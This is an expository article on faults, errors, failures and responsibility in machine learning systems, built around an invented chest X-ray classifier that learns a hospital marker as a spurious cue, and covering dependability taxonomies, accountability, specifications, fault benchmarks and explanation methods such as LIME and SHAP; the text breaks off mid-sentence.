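# Faults, failures and responsibility in machine learning systems

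## Faults, errors, failures and the kinds of responsibility

A fault in a machine learning system is a flaw in how people designed, trained or deployed it. A failure is an occasion on which the system behaves differently from how it should. Engineers developed this distinction for hardware and hand-written programs, where someone who sees a failure can usually search the design for the mistake that caused it. A machine learning system gets its behaviour from patterns in example data, so there may be no mistaken line of code to find. Researchers have built methods for explaining what a trained model does, and people now use these explanations to look for the fault behind a failure and to work out who should answer for the harm, though it is disputed whether explanations can do either.

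Take an invented classifier, a program that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". It computes

$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.3L + 0.4M$$

where L = 1 if the lung is visibly clouded, M = 1 if the image contains the small metal marker that one hospital's radiographers place beside the patient, and each is 0 otherwise. At a score of 0.5 or more the classifier reports pneumonia. A healthy patient at the hospital with the marker has L = 0 and M = 1, scores 0.6, and goes down as ill. The marker has nothing to do with lungs. It acquired its weight because most of that hospital's patients in the training images had pneumonia, so the marker predicted the diagnosis. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no sound link to it.

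Only the numbers are fictional. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well image networks trained in one hospital system worked in another. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) credits them with showing that a pneumonia model can learn to detect the hospital instead of the disease, and warns of the same problem in current screening programmes. Developers train a model at a large teaching hospital, where the scanner may stamp a code in the corner of every image, and then send the model to clinics whose scanners stamp a different code or none.

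Other objects in the picture can have the same effect. A chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, so a drain in the image reveals the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who measured one network's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, as 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays that had shown none, then ran existing classifiers on the images from before and after the change. In every classifier, the added disease shifted the predictions for all the other diseases. Diseases do occur together, so part of the shift could be sound inference, and the paper says only that shortcut learning is likely. But adding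 oedema (fluid in the lungs) also changed the score for hernia, which is harder to explain that way.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out definitions that engineers still use. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and correct service is behaviour that carries out that function. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Randell, who co-wrote the paper, insists in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures* (2008) that people keep the event, the state and the cause distinct, whatever they call them.

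In the healthy patient's case, the fault is the weight of 0.4 on the marker, which has been in the model since training ended. The marker appears in the image, so M becomes 1 and the model adds 0.4 to a score that should have stayed at 0.2. The resulting 0.6 is the error, a wrong value inside the system that nobody outside has seen yet. The failure occurs when the model compares 0.6 with its threshold and reports pneumonia, because the error has then reached the people who rely on the system.

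A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. For the classifier this depends entirely on the image. If clouded lungs always mean pneumonia and clear lungs never do, there are four possible patients:

| Patient | Score | Score without the marker's 0.4 | Report | State of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no marker | 0.2 | 0.2 | No pneumonia (correct) | Dormant |
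| Ill, no marker | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pneumonia (correct) | Dormant |
| Ill, marker | 0.9 | 0.5 | Pneumonia (correct) | Active: error, no failure |
| Healthy, marker | 0.6 | 0.2 | Pneumonia (wrong) | Active: error and failure |

For the ill patient with the marker, the score is too high by 0.4, but the report is right because 0.5 would also have cleared the threshold. Avizienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach a system's output. If most patients with the marker are ill, tests will mostly contain this harmless case and the model will look good. If the same model is then used in a hospital where healthy people also get the marker, it will start to fail. Whether an error is a failure also depends on where the system ends. If the screen shows the doctor the score and she treats the patients with the highest scores first, the score is part of the service, and showing 0.9 instead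 of 0.5 is a failure.

The input that activates a dormant fault is called the fault's activation pattern. Avizienis and colleagues would call the marker fault solid, because anyone who knows about the marker can trigger it at will. They think most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, meaning their triggers depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A marker fault in a real image network would be perfectly reproducible but very hard to find for someone who has no reason to try the marker.

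One system's failure can be the next system's fault. The false report enters the patient's record, a doctor relies on the record, and the patient gets antibiotics she does not need. For the hospital as a whole, the classifier's failure is a fault, the false entry is an error, and the needless prescription is a failure. Randell describes an endless chain of failure, fault and error that can run between interacting systems, from a part to the whole, and from a system to another that it creates. The last case matters a good deal for learned models because the training process creates the classifier, so when training fails to produce a sound model, the classifier has a fault from the start.

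Randell adds that a component's failure need not be a fault for the surrounding system, depending on how the system relies on that component. If a radiologist reads every image afresh and overrules the classifier, the patient goes home without antibiotics. Where nobody checks, the cause of a failure can be hard to trace. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 agentic systems, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks in many steps. It concludes that weak error handling and thin logging often hide the original cause, making even simple coding mistakes hard to diagnose.

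Some papers use these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. In this usage, the developers' oversight is the error, the weight of 0.4 is the fault, and the error comes first. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016), in *The landscape of software failure cause models*, keep the 2004 definitions of error and failure but narrow "fault" to a minimal set of deviations from correct code. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) likewise treats a fault as an internal defect.

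Under a strict reading of the narrower definition that Feinbube and colleagues adopt, the X-ray classifier has no fault, since every line of its code multiplies, adds and compares exactly as the programmers meant it to. The older, wider definition suits learned models better because, under it, the cause of an error can lie in the training images or in the decision to use the model somewhere new.

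### Judging what went wrong

A specification states what a system should do. Avizienis and colleagues define a failure as a system not carrying out its function, so a system can fail even when it meets its specification, if the specification described the function badly. Suppose the hospital's contract required only that the classifier agree with the archived diagnosis on 95 per cent of a set of test images, and it agreed on 97 per cent. The classifier has met the contract in full but still reports a healthy woman as ill, because the contract left out the requirement that the verdict depend on the lungs. People often notice such an omission only through its consequences, which is why the paper allows that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Many learned systems have no specification beyond a set of labelled examples, and some engineers, as in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt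 Model Performance* (2025), count every incorrect response as a failure and work with the probability of an incorrect response.

When the specification cannot settle whether a system has failed, something else has to judge. Randell calls this the "judgemental system", a third system alongside the one being judged and its environment. It may be a circuit that checks outputs as they appear, a person with a copy of the specification, or a court of enquiry long afterwards. Judges can disagree, the same judge can change her mind, and a judgemental system can itself fail in the eyes of a higher one. A script that compares the classifier's reports with the archive would accept the wrong report on the healthy patient if a clerk had filed the same wrong diagnosis, but a radiologist who looked at the image would reject it. Randell (2004) gives an earlier version of the idea in *Facing Up to Faults*,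 where a system fails if some other system judges, or could in principle have judged, that it did. Without the words "could in principle", a false diagnosis that nobody ever noticed would not count as a failure.

Naming the fault takes more judgement than naming the failure, because calling one cause the fault means holding that it, and not the others, should have been different. The healthy patient's report was clearly wrong, but it had several causes: the weight of 0.4, the choice of training images, the decision to release the model after testing it only on images from the same hospitals, and the radiographer's placing of the marker. The threshold was also a cause, since at 0.7 a score of 0.6 would have passed as healthy. If any one of these had been different, the patient might well have received a correct report. But radiographers are supposed to place markers, so few people would call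 the marker a fault. And a threshold of 0.7 would miss every ill patient without a marker, since they all score 0.5.

Every cause has further causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere, and she stops at something that should have been different. This is why a fault is defined as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. In *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, a diagram of the causal chain has the label "facility for stopping recursion".

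Suppose the developers had noticed the markers but decided not to crop them out because cropping would have taken a month. Avizienis and colleagues would class this as a deliberate, nonmalicious fault, which generally comes from a trade-off involving performance, convenience or money. They observe that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after a failure. If no healthy patient had ever turned up with a marker, the decision would have seemed a sensible way to save time.

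Their full classification sorts faults under eight headings. If nobody meant any harm, six are easy to fill in for the classifier: its fault arose in development, lies inside the system, is human-made, belongs to the software, has no malicious aim and is permanent. The other two, intent and capability, depend on whether the developers knew about the markers and whether they were competent to do the work, which nobody can establish by inspecting the model. Where a lack of competence may have led to injury or loss, a board of inquiry or a court will likely have to decide the question, according to the paper.

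### Four ways of being responsible

By that point the engineering question has become a question about people, and "responsible" is a less precise word than "fault". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. To illustrate them, suppose that a company built the classifier, a hospital bought it, a radiologist signs off its reports, and the healthy patient reacts badly to her antibiotics.

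Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame. Porter and colleagues count any cause, however minor. They suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The people who chose the training images, the radiographer who placed the marker and the classifier itself are all causally responsible for the patient's reaction.

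Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position or task. Some are mere tasks, while others are moral or legal duties. The framework includes criteria for identifying unreasonably demanding duties: a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. The radiologist has a role responsibility to check the classifier's reports, but this is hardly reasonable if the hospital gives her ten seconds for each.

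Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. Porter and colleagues define it in two steps. An outcome is attributable to someone who helped cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is also accountable, and so deserves resentment or a demand for an apology, if she fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another. A manager who knew about the markers and released the classifier anyway meets all these conditions, but the radiographer does not, because she could not have foreseen what a marker would do.

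Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. It concerns harm that has already occurred. Criminal liability generally requires both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Civil liability can arise in several ways, including negligence and product liability. The company and the hospital may each owe the patient damages for her reaction to the drugs.

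The classifier itself is responsible in only two of these senses: it was a cause, and it had a task. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally or legally responsible. No legal system treats them as persons, and they are not voluntary actors, since they cannot choose to act otherwise. This is the prevailing view, and other writers defend it on grounds such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. Nobody is likely to dispute it for a classifier that computes a weighted sum of two features.

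In this framework, causal responsibility is a necessary condition of both liability and moral responsibility. As a rule, so is failing to meet some duty or standard. Neither condition is sufficient. The law sometimes makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed, and in that case the employee's contribution satisfies the causal condition. In practice, people move very easily from identifying a cause to assigning blame. NHS England has advised those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", saying it is strongly associated with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is easy to overstate, and that overstating it means losing some of what a causal analysis could teach.

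The word "fault" makes it even easier to confuse a technical defect with wrongdoing, because lawyers and ordinary speakers use it for blameworthy conduct. Even Porter and colleagues describe a system as "at fault" in one place and say in another that companies may be. An engineer who reports a fault in the marker's weight is saying that something about the model should have been different. She is not yet saying that anybody behaved badly, and the developers may have followed the best practice of their day. It helps to use "fault" only for what the engineer found and "negligence" for the lawyer's sense.

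### Explanations of a model's behaviour

The invented classifier has only two inputs and three numbers, so anyone can read the formula and see what the marker does. A real image network may pass many thousands of pixel values through millions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them why it gave a particular patient a particular score.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, using a separate method from the one that makes the prediction. It therefore does not affect the prediction, and it can misdescribe the model even when the prediction is correct.

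A local explanation accounts for one output on one input. For the healthy patient, the explanation might be that the marker added 0.4 to her score and her lungs added nothing. It may not hold for the next patient, whose image may have no marker.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves on all its inputs. A complete global explanation of the invented classifier is that it reports pneumonia whenever the lung is clouded or the marker is present. By this rule, the classifier will also report pneumonia in healthy patients who are X-rayed in the future at the hospital with the marker.

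## Why learned systems blur the line between fault and failure

We can call a classifier's rule wrong only if we know both the rule and what the classifier should do, and nobody can fully specify what most learned models should do.

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares an ordinary function that returns the day after a given date with a model that detects cancer in radiology images. The programmer of the date function can state the right answer for every date in advance, so one wrong date is a bug, even if nobody thinks it worth fixing. No one can write down the rule that separates images with cancer from images without it, which is why developers train a model instead of writing a program. They have a general description of the task and a set of labelled examples, and they expect the model to be wrong about some patients.

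Kästner advises developers to ask whether a model fits its purpose, mistakes included, rather than whether it is correct. A single wrong prediction is no reason to reject it. His slides for a Carnegie Mellon University course he teaches with Sherry Wu, *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, contrast the "strict" correctness assumptions of ordinary software with the "weak" ones of machine learning, where 95 per cent accuracy may be pretty good. Researchers are trying to write better requirements for learned systems, but *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports that engineers still lack a systematic process for doing so.

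### Accepted error rates

Instead of a rule for each image, a developer and a customer can agree on a rate. *Developing AI Products Part 3* counts two things among the most important parts of an AI product's specification: the conditions in which the product should work, and the level of performance, such as accuracy, that it must reach in them. For the X-ray classifier *f*, such a statistical specification might read

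$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)\neq y\big)\le 0.05$$

where *x* is an image, *y* is the patient's true condition and *D* is the population of patients on whom the hospital will use the classifier. In words, the classifier may be wrong about at most five patients in a hundred.

This requirement applies to the whole population, so no single report can violate it. Some people conclude that a single wrong report is not a failure. They reason that the error about the healthy patient with the marker is one of the five in a hundred that everyone agreed to tolerate, so the classifier is doing what its makers promised.

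Kästner does not go that far. He thinks models have no specification at all, and he says explicitly that the difficulty is neither statistical noise nor a probabilistic specification. Most trained models are deterministic, so if the hospital ran the healthy patient's image a thousand times, it would get the same false report every time. The five per cent is the error rate across patients, not each patient's own risk, which is 100 per cent for a healthy person with a marker.

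The opposing position is that every harmful miss is a failure, whatever rate the contract allows. The 2004 definitions support this view because they define failure relative to the system's function. On this view, if the classifier met its specification and a patient still came to harm, the fault must lie in the specification or in the decision to deploy. Hollander (2025) calls a fault in the specification a "spec bug", meaning that the stated requirements fail to capture what people actually want, and suggests that it is perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. His company sells tools for testing automated vehicles, so he has an interest in this claim, but the X-ray contract that did not mention lungs fits his definition of a spec bug.

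Kästner argues for the same conclusion, though for another purpose. He suggests treating the learned model itself as a specification that training has derived from data. On this view, the code that runs the model implements the specification perfectly, and whatever is wrong with the model is wrong with the specification. The weight of 0.4 becomes a written requirement to treat the marker as evidence of pneumonia, which no doctor would have approved.

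Blaming the decision to deploy is harder, because the decision may have been a good one. Suppose radiologists working alone misjudge eight patients in a hundred and the classifier misjudges five. A hospital that rejects the classifier because of those five errors will harm three more patients in every hundred. Each of the five errors is still a failure. But calling the deployment a fault implies that the hospital should have decided otherwise, and one error cannot establish that. People who hold the statistical position make a different mistake. They treat a good reason for keeping the classifier as a reason to deny that anything went wrong for the patient.

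A better specification can bring the two positions closer together. Kästner recommends measuring accuracy separately on "slices", subsets of the test images that someone has chosen for a reason, such as rare cancers or patients of one age group. A contract could then set a limit for every slice *S*:

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid x\in S\big)\le \varepsilon_S$$

The classifier gets every healthy patient with a marker wrong, so it would fail any sensible limit on the error rate for that slice. As the slices get smaller, the contract becomes more like the specification of the date function, which defines a right answer for every input. But somebody has to think of slicing by marker, and anyone who did would probably have cropped the markers out already.

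DeepMind (2019) similarly criticized the usual way of testing models, which is to train on one set of data and test on another. This measures average performance, but DeepMind also wanted models to perform acceptably in the worst case. It freely called their shortcomings "bugs".

### Bugs that nobody answers for

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed "bugs" as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. People in the industry spoke of bugs as an inevitable, natural hazard of any substantial system, which implied that nobody had to answer for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made this excuse more convincing. In 1996 it may have been obvious that a developer who talked about bugs was dodging blame, but misclassification really does come with statistical models.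 When a model scores 100 per cent on a test, developers usually suspect that it has memorised its examples and will do badly on new ones.

The paper gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer with a tested accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as promised in the clinic, the developers can say they expected all the misclassifications. If it performs substantially worse, they can blame a "bug" and avoid admitting negligence or a poor match between the training images and the patients.

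It is difficult to show from a small sample that a model's error rate is higher than expected. A model whose true error rate is 6 per cent will make nine or more errors in a hundred images about one time in seven, assuming the errors are independent, so a bad month may be bad luck. The same model would make ninety or more errors in a thousand images less than one time in a thousand. A hospital can therefore tell a worse model from an unlucky one, but only if it assigns someone to count errors for long enough.

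Cooper and colleagues also describe how a developer can alternate between excuses. A patient's family rejects the reply that the model met its guaranteed accuracy, so the developer calls this particular error a bug. When the family rejects that too, the developer answers that the model is working according to its specification. Cooper and colleagues object that an error margin results from human decisions, and that developers who scapegoat the system treat the margin as a fixed property of the machine. People decided that 94 per cent accuracy was enough and chose the images used to measure it.

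Most of these cases are hypothetical, so they show that the excuse is available but not how often anyone uses it. The paper does give one real example. When critics found bias in a risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias. The paper also gives an example in which most researchers didn't use the excuse. They could have written off unfair discrimination as an unavoidable property of models trained on historical data, but most attributed it to biased or unbalanced data and started building training methods that could cope with such data. So what counts as inevitable can change. In ordinary software, better debugging tools have already led people to see some bugs they once considered inevitable as the result of carelessness.

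Kästner also wants developers to avoid the term "model bug", but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks "bug" is too strict because it suggests that any wrong prediction is a defect somebody ought to fix, whereas Cooper and colleagues think it is too lenient because it suggests a mishap that nobody could have helped. The word is not much use in an accident report because some readers will take it as an accusation and others as an excuse.

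### Faults without failures, failures without the fault

The earlier table of four patients assumed that every ill patient has a visibly clouded lung. Real pneumonia can be too faint to see on the image. Such a patient has L = 0, and if she also has no marker, the classifier gives her 0.2 and sends her home. Adding her to the example separates the marker fault from the failures:

| | Failure | No failure |
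|---|---|---|
| **Marker fault active** | Healthy, marker: scores 0.6, reported ill | Ill, visible clouding, marker: scores 0.9, correctly reported ill |
| **Marker fault dormant** | Ill, clouding too faint to see, no marker: scores 0.2, missed | Ill, visible clouding, no marker: scores 0.5, correctly reported ill |

An investigator who looks only at failures will now find two of them, and only the healthy patient's comes from the marker.

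The missed patient is the hard case. The images may have been too coarse, or perhaps the developers should have let the classifier pass doubtful cases to a radiologist. Either would be a fault separate from the marker. But it is also possible that nobody could have seen her pneumonia on any X-ray. On the statistical view, she is part of the five per cent. On the opposing view, the hospital failed her, though it may be impossible to name anything that anyone should have done differently, except order another kind of test.

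A fifth patient is ill, with clouding too faint to see, and her image has a marker. She scores 0.6, so the classifier correctly reports her as ill, but only because of the marker. Because of patients like her, repairing the fault can make the classifier look worse. Suppose the test set consists of 100 images from the hospital with the marker. Ninety-five of the patients are ill, 15 of them with clouding too faint to see, and five are healthy. The faulty classifier reports all 100 as ill and is right about 95. If the developers delete the marker's weight, the classifier gets the five healthy patients right but misses the 15 faint cases, and its accuracy drops to 85 per cent. If a contract required 95 per cent accuracy, the faulty classifier would meet the requirement and the repaired one would not.

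At a hospital where everyone gets a marker and only ten patients in a hundred are ill, two of them faintly, the faulty classifier still reports everyone as ill and is right about only ten. The repaired one is right about 98.

Real image networks also rely on features that predict the right answer but are invisible to people, according to work by Ilyas and colleagues described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021). A network trained to rely only on more robust features is less accurate on ordinary images. Most customers compare accuracy figures before they buy, so developers have some incentive to leave the invisible features in.

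The marker's weight may not even be a fault everywhere. Kästner describes cancer models that learned to read the scanner's identification number, which appears in every image. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too sick to move, so a mobile scanner's number predicts cancer. He thinks the model may rightly benefit from the number if the same staff will keep choosing scanners in the same way and nobody intends the model to replace their judgement. But if the pattern is an accident of data collection, the model's accuracy will collapse in use. The weight would be the same in both cases. Whether it is a fault depends on where people plan to use the model and what they want it to replace, and nobody can determine either by inspecting the weights.

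### Where a fault can sit

Cooper and colleagues divide the making of a model into stages, from formulating the problem and choosing data through training and evaluation to deployment and monitoring, often with different people at each. A fault can arise at any of them. For the X-ray classifier, these are some of the possibilities:

| Place | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The contract asks for agreement with the archive and does not mention lungs or markers |
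| Data | Most training images with a marker come from patients with pneumonia |
| Training code | A script puts images of the same patient in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the measured accuracy |
| Learned weights | The marker has a weight of 0.4 |
| Integration | The hospital's software files each report in the patient's record before a radiologist has seen it |
| Monitoring | Nobody compares the reports with later diagnoses |

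Several of these can be present at once, and some cause others. The lopsided data, for example, gave the marker its weight. In a model with three numbers, an engineer can set that weight to zero by hand, but it will come back if the developers retrain on the same images, which is a reason to locate the fault in the data. But the data may accurately record who came to that hospital, in which case the fault looks more like a decision to use those images for a purpose they did not suit.

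Training adds a further complication because it usually involves chance. Developers shuffle the examples before each run, and two runs with identical code and data can produce models that behave differently. Cooper and colleagues cite work by Forde and colleagues in which changing only the order of the training images made a tumour-detection model's performance vary surprisingly widely. If one run produces a model that misses tumours and another does not, there may be no line of code or training image that explains the difference. But the developers chose which run's model to release and how many runs to compare before releasing it.

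Williams and Yampolskiy prefer studying what makes a system prone to accidents to looking for a single root cause. They draw on normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. Their approach is sensible for a hospital deciding how much to rely on a classifier, but less helpful to an engineer deciding what to change in it.

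### Collections of real faults

Engineers have also collected faults that developers ran into in practice. In 2020, Humbatova and colleagues published a widely used taxonomy of deep-learning faults, based on code changes and problem reports from GitHub, where programmers share code; questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask for help; and interviews with practitioners and researchers. The taxonomy's main branches cover the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, the training process, the use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. The marker fault would belong under training, as a problem with the quality of the training data.

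A taxonomy tells engineers what kinds of fault exist. To find out whether a debugging tool works, they need the faults themselves, in a form they can run. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined the collections that researchers use for this and found them in poor shape. They started with 490 faults from five collections and set aside 185 as unsuitable. For the other 305, they asked four things:

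- Does the faulty code match the code in the original report?
- Does the repair match the one in the report?
- Are the training data the same?
- Are the data realistic, and not just random numbers?

Only 47 faults, or 15.4 per cent, met all four conditions. The researchers then dropped the conditions about data for faults that hardly depend on the data, tried to reproduce 90 faults, and succeeded with 49. A tool that does well on these collections may therefore have been solving problems that developers never had.

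The collections are also lopsided. Of the 305 faults, 142 come from a single set made up entirely of "tensor shape" faults, in which a programmer passes a block of numbers with the wrong dimensions from one part of a network to the next. Such a fault usually stops the program with an error message. The marker fault instead produces a classifier with excellent test results, so a programmer would see no reason to ask about it on Stack Overflow.

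Data faults are especially hard to collect as pairs of faulty and corrected versions. Jahangirova and colleagues excluded a study of 14 real datasets containing real errors because it did not supply such pairs. Other sets lacked repaired code, and the links to one collection of 64 faults were dead. Some researchers fill the gaps with artificial faults. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) describes a benchmark that combines real faults with ones planted by DeepCrime, a tool that damages working models in ways based on real mistakes, so the location of each planted fault is known.

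### Malfunction and insufficiency

To decide what to include in their study, Jahangirova and colleagues needed a definition of a fault that did not assume a complete specification. They count something as a deep-learning fault if the model's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error in developing or training it. The marker fault qualifies if overlooking the markers was such an error, but failing to detect pneumonia that no X-ray could reveal does not, even if the patient is harmed.

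The first half of the definition, "functionally insufficient", comes from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Carmakers had faced the same difficulty in a more dangerous setting. Their older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that loses power or a program that crashes. In these cases the system no longer does what its designers specified, and engineers can look for the part that broke. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when a system works exactly as designed, as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Under the standard, a functional insufficiency may lie in the specification, if it omits costumes, or in the system's performance, if it cannot recognise people wearing them.

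For carmakers, meeting the specification is not enough, because a hazard that arises without any malfunction is still a safety problem. Someone has to look for such hazards and reduce the risk. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that the car never errs. An error rate can therefore justify releasing a car, but a collision is still incorrect behaviour.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to the AI components of vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. These categories also fit an X-ray classifier reasonably well. The false report on the healthy patient with the marker is an insufficient output, because every calculation was correct but the answer was not good enough. A programming mistake that reversed the labels of some training images would be a systematic error.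 If a damaged memory chip changed the weight from 0.4 to 0.9, that would be a random hardware error, the kind that older engineering methods were best at finding.

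## What an explanation of one prediction can show

An engineer investigating the healthy patient's false report has one image, one score and one wrong answer. She will probably start by asking why the classifier gave that image a score of 0.6. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, asks the fuller question of why the model predicted this outcome rather than some alternative. Most people leave out the alternative, but the answer depends heavily on it.

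### Fitting a simple model near one image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which needs the image and the ability to run the classifier but no access to its weights. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many altered copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. This produces a table with one row per copy, containing the score and a list of 1s and 0s for the patches that remain and the patches that have gone. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the table, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily:

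$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *g* the simple model, *z* an altered copy of the image *x*, and *z′* its list of 1s and 0s. The weight π shrinks as a copy becomes less like the original, and Ω penalises long explanations. The result is a weight for each of a few patches, positive if the patch raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

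Suppose one patch of the healthy patient's X-ray covers the marker and another covers her lungs. Greying out the marker lowers the score by 0.4, so LIME gives the marker's patch a weight of +0.4. The lungs' weight depends on how the classifier treats grey. If it treats grey as clear lung, the score doesn't change and the lungs get 0. But healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and pneumonia makes them paler, so the classifier may well treat grey as clouding. In that case, greying out the lungs raises the score by 0.3, and LIME gives them −0.3.

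Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough for them to know which features, at most ten, mattered to each prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. The researchers also point out that LIME can't explain every prediction. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image accounts for the label, because the whole image is sepia. For the same reason, LIME would fail to explain an X-ray classifier that recognised a hospital by the overall brightness of its images.

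### Sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another widely used method, SHAP. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a cost or a gain among players who produced it together. The players are now the input features, and what they divide is the score:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

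*F* is the set of all features, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The formula gives the average change in the score when feature *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to stand in for it. In the simplest version, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, each missing feature takes its value from a reference input, the baseline. With two features there are only two orders, so the marker's share is

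$$\phi_M=\tfrac12\big[v(\{M\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{L,M\})-v(\{L\})\big]$$

The baseline is a patient with clear lungs and no marker. The marker gets ½(0.6 − 0.2) + ½(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4. Clouding gets nothing, because both patients have clear lungs.

Now take a patient with clouded lungs and a marker, who scores 0.9. The marker gets ½(0.9 − 0.9) + ½(0.6 − 0.6) = 0, and clouding gets ½(0.6 − 0.9) + ½(0.6 − 0.9) = −0.3. With a third possible baseline, the results are:

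| Baseline | Its score | Clouding | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, no marker | 0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Clouded lungs, marker | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Clouded lungs, no marker | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

Every row is correct, and in each one the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score of 0.6 and the baseline's score. The second row shows that this patient scored lower than an ill patient at the same hospital because her lungs are clear, but it does not explain why the model classified her as ill.

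Nobody would choose the second baseline to investigate this failure if they already suspected the marker. An engineer without a suspect might easily choose something equivalent. In practice people often compare a case with the average over a set of patients, and for a linear model with independent features Lundberg and Lee give a short formula for the result:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,\big(x_i-E[x_i]\big)$$

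If a quarter of the images in that set have a marker, the healthy patient's marker gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.3. If the hospital instead compares her with its own patients, who all have markers, the marker gets 0.4 × (1 − 1) = 0, as it does for every other patient there. Explanations based on this hospital's data therefore completely hide a fault that does harm there. A hospital could choose this comparison in good faith, and a developer who preferred not to find the fault could choose it on purpose. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from a fixed baseline are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline, and that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one.

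People often defend Shapley attribution by citing Lundberg and Lee's theorem that it is the only method of its kind with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the theorem gives a unique answer only after someone has defined *v*(*S*), and researchers have defined it in many ways. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ones: filling in missing features with random draws from the data, with draws from cases that share the known features, or with values that follow the causal structure of the data.

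Shapley values computed by drawing from similar cases can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model did not use seven of them, yet this method gave all seven non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

The same thing could happen after a repair to the X-ray classifier. Suppose the developers delete the marker's weight, so that the score is 0.2 + 0.3*L*. Half of the patients have a marker, and 80 per cent of those have clouded lungs, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The average score is 0.35, but among patients with a marker it is 0.44. Learning about the healthy patient's marker before her lungs therefore raises the expected score by 0.09, while learning about it afterwards changes nothing. The average of these two changes is +0.045, so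 an engineer checking the repair would wrongly conclude that the classifier still uses the marker.

### Gradients and counterfactuals

Gradient saliency needs no baseline. In the version by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an engineer supplies an image, a network and a class, and computes how fast the score for that class changes with each pixel:

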